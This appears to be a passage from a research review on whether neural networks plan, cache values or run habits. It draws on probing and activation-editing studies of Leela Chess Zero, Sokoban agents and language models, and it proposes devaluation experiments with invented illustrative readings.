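The method of decoding and then disrupting future moves comes largely from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. From 900,000 puzzles with one winning first move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. They asked whether Leela represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

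Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could test h4 directly. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed board into the original one, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a copy of Leela with random weights.

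Because the probe decoded only moves, the best evidence that Leela also uses information about what a future move would achieve comes from its attention heads, the components that pass information between squares. Some heads connect squares that are a rook's move apart, and others do the same for knights or bishops. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the square where the rook would land. This should keep the rest of the network from using information about what the rook could do from there. Across puzzles that continued beyond the third move, blocking the heads for the type of piece that made that move lowered the log-odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A stored sequence would not need this information, because its steps would run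 regardless of their outcomes.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position, so it can't carry a sequence over from one move to the next. After the pawn takes the knight, the network has to find the rook move again from the new board. It could still have stored a pattern in which a certain arrangement of pieces triggers both the knight sacrifice and the rook move. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela does consider alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions. Considering alternatives is easier to explain by planning than by a single stored pattern, though one position might trigger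 several patterns.

Being able to decode a continuation also doesn't mean that the network is about to play it. Sandmann and colleagues could decode the later moves of the solution even in puzzles where Leela's final layers switch to a different first move.

The chess results provide less evidence about revision. The changed boards show that Leela's first move depends on small details of the position, but the team chose those changes because they had that effect. The probe's accuracy was measured on puzzles that Leela solves, and it doesn't show whether the decoded third move changes when the board does.

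### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban offers better evidence about revision. In this puzzle game, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that plays the game well. Its memory holds a set of activations for every square, and the most studied version updates this memory three times before each move. The network learns from reward alone and has no built-in game model or planning procedure.

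In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave each square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. A label was "never" if that event didn't happen again in the episode. Linear probes that read only a square's own 32 activations predicted both labels much better than probes of the input. When the predictions were drawn on the board as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes decoded moves and their effects on the boxes, but not reward.

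The team then edited these routes. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow towards the long one. The edit counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

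| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same edit with random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits clearly influence behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the agent follows a whole plan. The team repeated the "never" edit at every step, so it could also have steered an agent that chose one step at a time. But in the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

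The agent also seems to need time to work out a route. In another set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor that contains another box. Pushing the first box straight onto the target shuts the agent out of the corridor. Bush and colleagues let the agent stand still for up to five steps before acting. With the shortest corridor, of two squares, it solved at least half the levels without extra time, but with a corridor of 14 squares it needed three extra steps to do so. A stored sequence should be available immediately, however long the corridor. While the agent waited, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end of the corridor until it reached the entrance, and the agent's first move then changed.

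Bush and colleagues also changed the walls after an episode had begun. When a new wall blocked the planned route for a box, the decoded plan switched to another route in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, it behaves a little like the agent that plans once and then stops checking, except that it still replans when its route is blocked. These examples are illustrations from hand-made levels, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agent revises its plans.

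Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another DRC on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited activations to send a box in a chosen direction, the agent complied 49.3% of the time. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when success in any one of the three alternative directions was enough. When the team forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it, whereas a stored sequence should have continued. However, the edits changed only the current square and left the rest of the old plan in memory, which may have made it easier for the agent to recover.

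### How the Sokoban plan keeps up with the board

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same kind of network and showed why its plans respond to the board. They could read the plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map with one number per square, and 59 of them represent routes. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. When the team erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

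The network builds a route by extending it one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes position, which is part of what a model of the game would contain. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and weaken it until another can take over. In one level, the team made the numbers near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

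A plan in this form differs from a stored sequence in two ways. It is organised by place instead of by order, so an agent that finds a box on an unexpected square can use whatever direction the map gives there. It also advances in response to what the agent observes. After a move, the new image shows the agent or the box in a new position, and this input cancels the activation for that move. If a researcher blocked a push so that the box stayed where it was, that activation should remain and the agent should try again, whereas a sequence that runs without checking would go on to its next step.

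The plan doesn't seem to include a separate estimate of reward for each route. In the 2024 study, a linear probe of the whole memory predicted the critic's output with an R² of 97.7% to 99.7%, depending on the layer, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of values for competing plans. They think the probe mostly counted the squares the agent was going to step on. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, so the number of steps left nearly determines the value.

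In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues compare the route channels to action values, because targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the higher one. Unlike action values, though, the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they link a box to a target sooner, and the team was able to use this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

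An agent can plan flexibly towards a goal that never changes, so planning alone does not show that it is sensitive to devaluation. The DRC finds new ways to get boxes to targets, but the image it receives shows where the targets are, not what they are worth. If a target stopped earning reward, a network with frozen weights could not detect the change and would presumably keep planning routes there. The DRC's response to a new wall is good evidence that it is not following a stored sequence of moves, but these experiments did not vary what the targets were worth, so they did not test whether its plans would respond to that change.

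### Planning ahead in language models

In a language model, a stored sequence might be a familiar phrase or a standard way of setting out an answer. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict features of a response from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The features included the length of the response, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which of four animals would appear in a story, and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes did better than chance on all of these features, and also on a different set of prompts for the same task. Within each family of models, the probes made better predictions for larger models.

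Dong and colleagues count a successful prediction as evidence of planning, which is a lenient standard. Their models always wrote the most likely next word, so the prompt and the weights determined every feature of the response, even if the model never planned beyond the next word. A probe could predict a long solution by detecting that the problem was hard, or predict the length of a standard answer that the model had memorised.

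The team also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose near the end. They suggest that models begin with an overview, then focus on local details and return to the larger aim at the end. But they had trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so accuracy could also fall because the model stores the same information differently once it is writing. A model can also use its prompt activations while it writes, so it needn't copy a plan into its activations for every later word.

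Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea and also shapes the preceding words to fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first rather than "a". They found that this ability increased with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models that planned had features representing "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters had the beginnings of this mechanism. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

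The second half of this definition excludes a model that merely predicts what comes next well. It doesn't fully exclude a stored phrase, since a model might retrieve "an accountant" as one unit. A researcher can easily check for this in text by changing the first word after the model has written it. If "an" becomes "a", a model that responds to the change should choose another word, such as "bookkeeper". A model retrieving a stored phrase would continue with "accountant" despite the bad grammar. As at the fork, a model that had chosen "accountant" by planning might also continue with it, so the researcher would need to compare the result with results for phrases the model had rarely seen.

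### Signals at the start and end of a routine

Neuroscientists have found a marker for learned sequences in animals. In *Start/stop signals emerge in nigrostriatal circuits during sequence learning*, Jin and Costa (2010) trained mice to press a lever a set number of times for a reward. They recorded from the striatum and from the substantia nigra, a region that supplies it with dopamine. Some neurons changed their activity specifically before the first press of a series or at the last one. These signals emerged as the mice learned. Movement speed, elapsed time and the value of the action did not explain them. Mice with a genetic change that impaired the striatum did not develop the signals normally and had trouble learning the sequence.

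Smith and Graybiel (2013), in *A dual operator view of habitual behavior reflecting cortical and striatal dynamics*, recorded this kind of activity in rats running a T-shaped maze for food and compared it with the results of a devaluation test. Early in training, while devaluation still affected the rats' choices, activity in the dorsolateral striatum became concentrated at the start and end of the run. A similar pattern appeared in the infralimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, only after much more training, around when the rats became insensitive to devaluation. When they then devalued a reward, the cortical pattern weakened but the striatal one persisted. The striatal pattern therefore seems to mark a practised run, and an animal can show it while still adjusting to the reward's value.

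In a network, a comparable sign would be a direction in the activations along which readings are high at the first and last steps of a practised sequence and low in between. This pattern should develop with practice and be absent when the agent takes the same actions in an unfamiliar order. However, readings could also be high at the start and end of an episode because the level is new at the start and the reward is closest at the end, where state value is usually highest. Placing the sequence in the middle of longer episodes and varying the distance to the reward would help control for these effects.

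A burst of activity at the start could also come from planning. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the agent often walked in a circle during its first few steps, and its decoded plan improved faster while it circled than at comparable moments in other episodes. When the team let it wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, so it had probably been circling to gain time to plan.

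A researcher could use steering to find out what a start signal does, by adding the signal in a situation where the agent normally does something else. If the agent then performs the whole sequence, the signal probably launches it. If the agent performs only the first action and then returns to what it was doing, the signal may represent only that action.

### Changing the observation halfway

The most direct test for a stored sequence is to change the observation after the first action and check whether the second action still follows. Dezfouli and colleagues used this logic with people, whose first choice sometimes led to an unexpected slot machine. A researcher can control the comparison more closely in a network.

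Suppose long training has taught an agent to walk down a passage and turn left at a blue fork. In separate training, it has learned to turn right at a green fork. The researcher freezes the weights, lets the agent walk down the usual passage, and then shows it the green fork. Both forks are familiar, so novelty can't explain a wrong turn. A probe should also confirm that the activations now encode the green fork, since a network that hasn't detected the change can't respond to it.

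The researcher needs two reference points, the agent's choice at the blue fork after the usual walk and its choice when it starts at the green fork with its memory cleared. Suppose it turns left 95% of the time in the first case, 10% in the second, and 70% in the test. The log-odds of turning left are then 2.94, −2.20 and 0.85, and the share of the old preference that survives the change is

(0.85 + 2.20)/(2.94 + 2.20) = 0.59

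A share near 0 means the agent chooses based on its current observation. That would be evidence against a stored sequence, but it would fit planning, cached values and habit strengths equally well. A share near 1 means the earlier step, or information the network retains from it, determines the turn. A cached value or habit strength for the green fork alone could not produce that result, because both favour turning right there.

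A share in between could mean that the agent runs the sequence only sometimes, or that memory and observation both affect every choice. The probabilities on individual test runs can distinguish these possibilities. If the probability of turning left is near 100% on most runs and near 0% on the rest, the agent is probably switching between two ways of choosing. If it is close to 70% on every run, the two influences are probably mixed.

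If the passage gives a clue about where the pellet is, the agent also has good reason to let the walk influence its turn. The task should therefore show everything relevant at the fork, so that the earlier step has no bearing on which turn is better. A second group of agents should learn the same two actions in varied orders. If they switch at the green fork and the practised agents don't, general slowness in updating memory can't explain the difference.

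The researcher can also run the test in reverse by copying the recurrent activations from an agent that has just walked down the passage into one that starts at the green fork. If the second agent then turns left, the copied activations are enough to produce the next step of a walk it never took. As a control, the researcher can copy activations from an agent that has just taken an equally long walk down a different passage.

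A language model usually has its earlier actions in the prompt, so a researcher can remove or rewrite that record while keeping the current observation fixed. If the next action changes even though the changed steps have no bearing on which action is best, the model is probably continuing an action sequence. This test is unnecessary for the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, because its only input is the current board.

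## An experiment that would separate the accounts

The mid-sequence test can detect a stored sequence, but an agent that responds to the new fork may still be acting on a cached value, a habit strength or a preference learned by policy gradient. To tell these apart, a researcher has to control how the agent learns an action, devalue the outcome, and then read and edit what the network stores. The design below does this for a recurrent agent that walks down passages to forks. Researchers have carried out parts of it, but on different networks.

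### Training and devaluation

The agent learns many forks, each a different colour. At each fork, one turn leads to red pellets and the other to equally valuable blue ones. The researcher independently varies how many pellets the better turn brings and how often the agent visits the fork. This separates cached values from habit strengths; the two grew identically in the earlier example of 20 repetitions. Training has to stop before the rarely visited forks catch up, because every habit strength approaches 1 with enough practice.

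At some forks, the researcher should force the agent to repeat an unrewarded turn, since it wouldn't do so by choice. Whether forced turns teach the network anything depends on the learning rule. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, forced a card-game agent to take certain cards in half of its training games, but excluded those choices from the policy's learning signal. An experiment on habit would have to include forced choices in that signal. Even then, an unrewarded turn changes nothing under REINFORCE. A network can strengthen an action through repetition alone only if part of its training favours agreement with its own earlier actions, such as a penalty for departing from a slower-learning copy of itself. A researcher who knows the training algorithm can therefore sometimes rule out habit strengths before probing the network.

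To devalue the red pellet, the researcher freezes the weights and begins an episode by placing the agent beside a red pellet several times, giving no reward when the agent eats it. The agent then starts down the passage. Its recurrent memory holds what it has just learned about the pellet, while its weights are unchanged. This works only if the agent has learned to use such experience, so training must include a separate set of changeable forks, where pellets of either colour often stop bringing reward during an episode. The test episode ends as soon as the agent turns, so the missing reward cannot affect later choices.

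### Confirming that the action persists

Each test episode needs a matching episode with the same starting conditions, but in which the blue pellets become worthless instead of the red ones. Suppose left leads to red pellets and right to blue ones, with the same action values as earlier (0.9 for left and 0.6 for right) and the same 80% preference for left. An agent that acts on the new values should turn left about 6% of the time when red pellets are worthless and 98% of the time when blue pellets are. A fully persistent agent turns left 80% of the time in both episodes.

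De Wit and colleagues failed five times to produce habits in people by extra training, and many networks may also stay flexible however long they train. Testing copies saved at several points in training shows whether the agent's persistence after devaluation developed with practice. If the agent ignored the devaluation from the start, it may never have learned which pellet the turn brings.

The researcher also has to check each network's knowledge separately. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues excluded 16 of their 123 participants for failing to match the pictures to their outcomes after training, and found habit-like responding more often among people who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. The researcher can check whether a network leaves the pellet alone when standing next to it and whether it avoids the pellet at the changeable forks. A network could pass both checks and still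 treat the practised fork as a different context, so the test also needs evidence from the activations at that fork.

### Reading the old and new values

A probe fitted before devaluation can't distinguish the old value from the new one, because the two are equal until then. Suppose one activation holds the old value and another the new value, and both start at 0.9 for turning left. A probe with a penalty on large weights gives each activation a weight of 0.5 and correctly outputs 0.9. After devaluation, the new value drops to 0, and the probe outputs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. The network still holds both values in full, but this output makes it look as if the network has only half registered the change.

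The researcher should therefore fit the probes on episodes in which the two values differ. For example, the researcher could test forks whose better turn brings one or two pellets, each worth 1 when intact, both with the pellets intact and with the pellets made worthless. The old values are 1 and 2 in both conditions, while the new values are 1 and 2 with intact pellets and 0 with worthless ones. Over these four cases, the correlation between old and new value is 0.30 instead of 1, so the researcher can use a separate probe to test for each. The controls for probes described earlier also apply.

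A third probe predicts which pellet the turn leads to. Forks with red pellets differ in how many they give, so the colour alone doesn't determine the old value. But a network that predicts "two red pellets" holds enough information for a probe to recover the old value, even if the network now assigns red pellets a value of zero.

### Editing them

To edit the old value, the researcher needs a vector that changes the value of a turn without containing the preference for that turn, because adding the preference would change the choice under any account. Comparing forks with strong and weak preferences would produce a vector that contains the preference. Comparing forks with equal preferences wouldn't work either, because in a network that acts on values, the difference in value between the turns would also be the same at those forks.

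One solution is to include forks with only one open exit in training. At a fork where only the left exit is open, the agent turns left whether two pellets lie ahead or one, so there is no preference to learn. If the agent visits the two-pellet and one-pellet versions equally often, the average difference in activations between them gives a vector for the value of turning left. The researcher then subtracts this vector from the activations at a fork where both exits are open and measures the log-odds. The vector might represent the value of the whole situation instead of the left turn, which is one reason to try the procedure first on a network known to act on values.

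The vector for the new value comes from comparing the same one-exit fork when the pellets are intact and when they are worthless. The vector for the outcome's identity comes from comparing a one-exit fork that leads to red pellets with one that leads to the same number of blue pellets, while both are still good. If red is now worthless and the edit makes the agent expect blue, an agent that consults current worth should turn that way more often. An object that had never been worth anything would be a poor substitute for the blue pellet, because its forks would also have lower cached values.

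Finally, the researcher runs the mid-sequence test from the previous section.

### What each explanation predicts

The tables assume that a single mechanism controls the choice. A network may also hold values that it doesn't use, for instance in a critic, so a "no" in the first table means only that the mechanism alone is no reason to expect a reading. The fifth explanation is a planner that did not register the devaluation, or did not apply it at this fork.

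| Explanation | Old value readable at the fork? | New value readable? | Coming pellet readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Yes: the choice depends on it | No: the store hasn't changed | No: the store holds an amount of reward, not its source |
| Habit strength | No: repetition doesn't reveal reward once the two vary independently | No: reward plays no part | No: the outcome plays no part |
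| Policy-gradient preference | In part: reward shaped the preference | No: the preference changes only through acting | No: the source of the reward doesn't matter |
| Stored sequence | Before the first step, perhaps, but evaluation then stops | Before the first step, perhaps, when the agent decides whether to start | Before the first step, perhaps, but later steps don't need it |
| Planner that missed the devaluation | Yes: it calculates with the pellet's former worth | No: it lacks or ignores the information | Yes: it needs this prediction to calculate a value |

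The second table covers training and interventions. Repeating the devaluation means letting the agent find the pellet worthless again, this time in the passage that leads to the fork.

| Explanation | What increases persistence | Lowering the old value | Repeating the devaluation | Changing the fork mid-walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached value | Larger rewards: repetition only brings the store closer to them | Fewer left turns: the agent compares values | No change: the agent still hasn't made the turn | Follows the new fork: it has its own stored value |
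| Habit strength | Repetition, even without reward | No change: the agent consults no value | No change: reward plays no part | Follows the new fork: it has its own strength |
| Policy-gradient preference | Rewarded repetition: unrewarded turns teach nothing | No change: the actor doesn't use the estimate | No change: the preference changes only through acting | Follows the new fork: it has its own preference |
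| Stored sequence | Repetition in a fixed order | No change at the fork: evaluation has stopped | Fewer starts, but the same turn once started | Makes the old turn: the next step is already set |
| Planner that missed the devaluation | Anything that hides the change, such as unfamiliar surroundings | Fewer left turns: the agent expects less | Fewer left turns, once it registers the loss | Follows the new fork, unless it planned only once |

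Together, the interventions in the table separate all but two of the five explanations. Lowering the old value changes the choice of both an agent with a cached value and a planner that missed the devaluation. Repeating the devaluation then distinguishes between them. Changing the fork identifies a stored sequence. Habit strengths and policy-gradient preferences respond alike to every intervention in the table, so the researcher has to separate them through training, by checking whether unrewarded repetition adds to persistence.

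The most informative result would be a drop in left turns, of about the predicted size, when the researcher lowers the old value in a network shown to have registered the devaluation. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that this drop would occur 70% of the time if the network acts on a cached value and 5% of the time if it acts on a habit strength. Observing it would multiply the odds in favour of a cached value by 14. Not observing it would multiply the odds in favour of a habit strength by only about three (0.95/0.30), because the edit can miss its target.

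Reading the old value from the activations is relatively weak evidence for a cached value. If the reading had a 95% chance of succeeding with a cached value and a 60% chance with a habit strength in a network that also has a critic, success would multiply the odds of a cached value by only about 1.6. Persistence that grows with training is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a cached value approaching its final level, a stronger habit, a stronger preference or a newly formed sequence.

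### Three networks with known mechanisms

The researcher can build three reference networks, with the same design and number of layers as the network under test, to learn what these measurements look like when the answer is known. The value network learns action values from reward and chooses by comparing them. The imitator learns to copy the value network's turns from a record of that network's inputs and actions, with all rewards removed. The sequence network receives input from the passage once, selects a series of moves and produces them in order, with its input blocked until the series ends.

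The imitator is the baseline for the value probe, because any value information the probe decodes from it was not learned from reward. The probe may still decode a lot, since the value network turns left more consistently where left is worth more, and the imitator learns those frequencies. *SQIL* (2019), a paper on imitation learning, makes the related point that a copied policy can be written as a function that looks like an action value. When trained by copying alone, this function gives high values to the demonstrated actions without taking their consequences into account. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested the standard analysis on simulated policy neurons, it gave misleading results in much the same way.

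The comparison is fair only if the imitator matches the value network's choice probabilities at the practised forks. A poor copy would contain less information about value because it had learned less, and would set the floor too low.

The following readings are invented. The last row is a network whose mechanism is unknown and which persisted after devaluation.

| Network (invented readings) | R² for the old value | Change in log-odds when the old value falls by 0.9 | Share of the old preference that survives a changed fork |
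|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 0.80 | −3.8 | 0.02 |
| Imitator | 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Sequence network | 0.30 | −0.1 | 0.97 |
| Network under test | 0.62 | −0.4 | 0.06 |

At a temperature of 0.22, lowering the value of turning left by 0.9 should reduce the log-odds of turning left by 0.9/0.22 = 4.1. The value network's log-odds changed by −3.8, which shows that the edit has almost its full expected effect in a network of this design. The sequence network's result of 0.97 shows that the changed fork can be used to detect a stored sequence.

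The probe predicts the old value with an R² of 0.62 in the network under test, compared with 0.35 in the imitator and 0.80 in the value network. That is 60% of the way from the imitator to the value network, so the network under test probably learned something about value from reward. But its response to the edit is 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the imitator and 3.8 for the value network, which is only 6% of the way. If responses varied by about 0.2 among separately trained imitators, this one would be indistinguishable from theirs. The network seems to encode the old value but make little use of it when it turns. The result at the changed fork is evidence against a stored sequence, which leaves a habit strength or a policy-gradient preference. A researcher who had only the probe score would probably have chosen the cached-value account.

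The floor is likely to be higher in language models, because an imitator made by fine-tuning a pretrained model on another model's transcripts has already learned about success and failure from its pretraining text. Han and colleagues found that the effects of their reward and punishment vectors largely remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

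In Han and colleagues' maze, a language model learned to move to designated squares for a reward. A researcher could devalue one of those squares through an instruction, a statement in the context, or further training.

A model can obey an instruction such as "avoid set squares" without considering what anything is worth, so its obedience would be little evidence of how it had been choosing before. A statement such as "set squares are now worth minus 20 points" is closer to the animal procedure, because the model has to combine it with what it knows about where each move leads. Neither method alters the weights, so a value stored in them would survive. The model may still overlook or misread the statement, so the researcher should ask it what a set square is now worth. This should be done in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking in the same one could prompt the model to reconsider.

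The prompts also have to match in everything except the worth of the outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) provides a template. It gave seven models pairs of prompts that asked for the same piece of writing and differed only in the outcome promised for success. Judges who couldn't see the outcome then compared the results. As its title indicates, a model's preference for an outcome doesn't always make it work harder for that outcome. A devaluation test therefore needs to establish first that the outcome influences the choice. Otherwise, a model would look habitual even if set squares had never influenced its choice.

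Language models can also repeat an action because it appears earlier in the prompt, regardless of whether they were trained on it. *DeLoop* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents ran over their task limit mostly because they repeated earlier content. If the prompt shows ten moves to set squares, the model may make an eleventh by continuing the pattern. The test should start with no earlier moves in the prompt, or with a record in which each kind of move appears equally often.

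To produce a habit, the researcher needs a cue that reliably goes with one action. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to select a tool because of a superficial cue in the prompt, though the effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task was below about 80%. The researcher could therefore train one group of models with a cue that almost always goes with the same tool, and a comparison group with a weaker correlation.

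Further training is the riskiest method because it can change the value the experiment is meant to leave alone. Suppose a network computes values as V(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features of situation s and w is a list of weights. Training beside the worthless pellet changes w in proportion to φ(pellet), so the value of any other option changes in proportion to the overlap between its features and the pellet's. If turning left has an overlap of 0.3, relative to the pellet's overlap of 1 with itself, then lowering the pellet's value by 1 also lowers the value of turning left by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. That equals the value of turning right, so the agent now turns left half the time and looks partly sensitive to devaluation, although it has done no planning.

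A researcher who uses further training should check the old value at the fork before and after it, and should also train a second copy for equally long on a pellet that plays no part in the test. Training that lets the agent act is even less suitable. When Wang and colleagues continued training one character's agent after a game update, the representations that changed most were those of the character's two altered cards. That is ordinary relearning from experience, which a devaluation test has to exclude.

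### What researchers have already tested

Some trained networks can revise a value without acting on it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained recurrent actor-critic networks on series of related tasks, giving each network its previous action and reward as input. After they froze the weights, the networks kept learning through changes in their activations, an effect called *meta-reinforcement learning*.

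One of the tasks had two steps. The agent's first action led to its usual second stage 80% of the time and to the other stage otherwise. One stage gave a reward with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. Suppose an action leads to its unusual stage and the agent wins. An agent that only credits its last action will repeat it, whereas one that knows the task's structure will switch to the action that usually leads to the winning stage. The frozen networks behaved like the agent that knows the structure. In one of the eight networks, the prediction errors calculated from its value estimates also matched a planner's (r² = 0.89). They had almost no relation to the part of a cached-value learner's errors that the planner's errors did not explain.

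Another task came closer to devaluation. Only one of two targets earned a reward, and the rewarded target occasionally switched. After the network experienced a switch at one target, its value estimate for the other also changed, before it tried that other target again. But these networks had been trained on rewards that kept changing, which discourages habits. The main experiments did not devalue a well-practised outcome. The team related single units to choice value but did not edit that value to test whether choices would change. It did alter the prediction error that one version of the network received as input, which shifted the network's choices.

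Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, came closer to a test of habit. Their agent has two recurrent networks, a main policy π and a simpler policy π₀, and training maximises

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here E[R] is the expected reward under π, L(π₀) measures how complex the simple policy is, and L(π|π₀) measures how far the main policy departs from it. The constant λ sets the weight of these two penalties. π₀ appears only in the penalties, so it comes to reproduce what π does most often, much as an imitator would. After that, π is penalized for doing anything else.

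Moskovitz and colleagues rewarded an action for varying lengths of time and then broke the link between action and reward. The longer the agent had trained, the more slowly it gave up the action, and removing π₀ reduced this effect. But the test changed the relation between action and reward, not the worth of an outcome, and the agent kept learning throughout. The team also didn't look for old and new values, which matters because a probe might still recover an estimate of reward from π₀ even though π₀ contains no explicit one.

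The card-game agent provides an unplanned test of habit. One card had given energy every time the agent played it, but a game update made it give energy only if another card had already left the fight that turn. Without retraining, the agent's win rate with one character fell by 10 percentage points, and restoring this card's original rule alone recovered the full loss. When training resumed under the new rule, the agent's interest in the card halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The researchers then restored the original rule. The agent refused the card all 156 times it was offered, and it took 400 to 500 million decisions of further training to regain about half its former interest.

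A low cached value would explain the refusals, and so would a low preference, since neither changes while the agent avoids the card. The first loss is harder to interpret. The network receives each card as a name and a set of attributes, so it may have had no way to see the new rule. The update also changed what the card does, not what energy is worth. An agent can respond well to one kind of change and badly to the other if it stores how often each situation follows an action, M(s,a,s′), and multiplies this by current rewards:

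Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) R(s′)

This stored prediction is a *successor representation*, one of the kinds Carvalho and colleagues review. If the pellet becomes worthless, R changes and the agent turns away at once. If the pellet keeps its value but the left exit now leads to an empty room, M is out of date and the agent keeps turning left. A successor representation could therefore explain an agent that keeps turning left after a change in the rules, but not one that does so after outcome devaluation.

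Several simulations include a proper devaluation, but they use models whose mechanisms were chosen by their designers. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* lowers a reward from 1 to 0 without any contact between agent and environment. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* tests its agent after between 1 and 40 training sessions, and includes a version in which all learning stops before the test. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* simulates rats with a hand-built model of brain regions, both intact and with parts removed. The designer of such a model can change the outcome's worth directly. A trained network has no labelled number for worth, so the researcher has to convey the change through experience or find where the network represents it.

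*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) applied a different test from animal psychology to language models. As in a classic experiment with rats in mazes, the models explored without reward before being trained with it. They ended up performing slightly better than models trained with reward throughout, although a larger model got worse on some tests under both methods. This shows that models can benefit from unrewarded experience, but the experiment did not test whether they keep repeating a rewarded behavior after the reward has lost its value.

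Together, these studies varied the amount of training, froze the weights, produced persistence, related activity to value and removed a habit-like component. None read the old and new values of a devalued action in a trained network and then edited each to see whether the choice changed. Distinguishing a cached value from the other accounts depends mainly on that test.

### Mixtures and stages of training

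One action can have several causes at once. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that goal-directed and habitual control may jointly produce the same behaviour, which makes its source hard to infer from the outside. Because the design varies reward and repetition independently, a researcher can estimate how much each contributes to the choice:

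log-odds of turning left = a ΔQ_old + b ΔQ_new + c ΔH

Each Δ is the difference between left and right in old value, new value or habit strength. As an example with invented numbers, if two forks differ only in that ΔQ_old is 0.5 greater at one, and the log-odds there are 1.0 higher, then a = 1.0/0.5 = 2. If a difference of 0.4 in ΔH goes with a difference of 1.2 in the log-odds, then c = 1.2/0.4 = 3. At a fork where ΔQ_old is 0.3 and ΔH is 0.6, old value contributes 0.6 to the log-odds and habit contributes 1.8, so habit accounts for three quarters of their combined contribution.

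A policy-gradient preference could produce a similar pattern because it grows with both reward and repetition, although the network would hold only one quantity. Editing the values distinguishes the two cases. Lowering the old value by 0.3 should reduce the log-odds by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in a true mixture, but should have no effect in a network with only a learned preference. Editing the new value gives b in the same way, and shows whether the devaluation affects the network's choice even where other influences outweigh it.

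The researcher should also estimate these effects separately for frequently and rarely visited forks. A network might act from habit at the frequently visited forks and from a cached value at the rarely visited ones, in which case an average over all forks would not accurately describe either group.

The balance between stored values and habit may also change as training continues. If habit takes over, lowering the old value should have a large effect on copies saved early in training and a small one on later copies, even as persistence grows. The probes have to be refitted for every copy, because training can change the directions that represent value, and an old probe might then miss a value that the network still represents.

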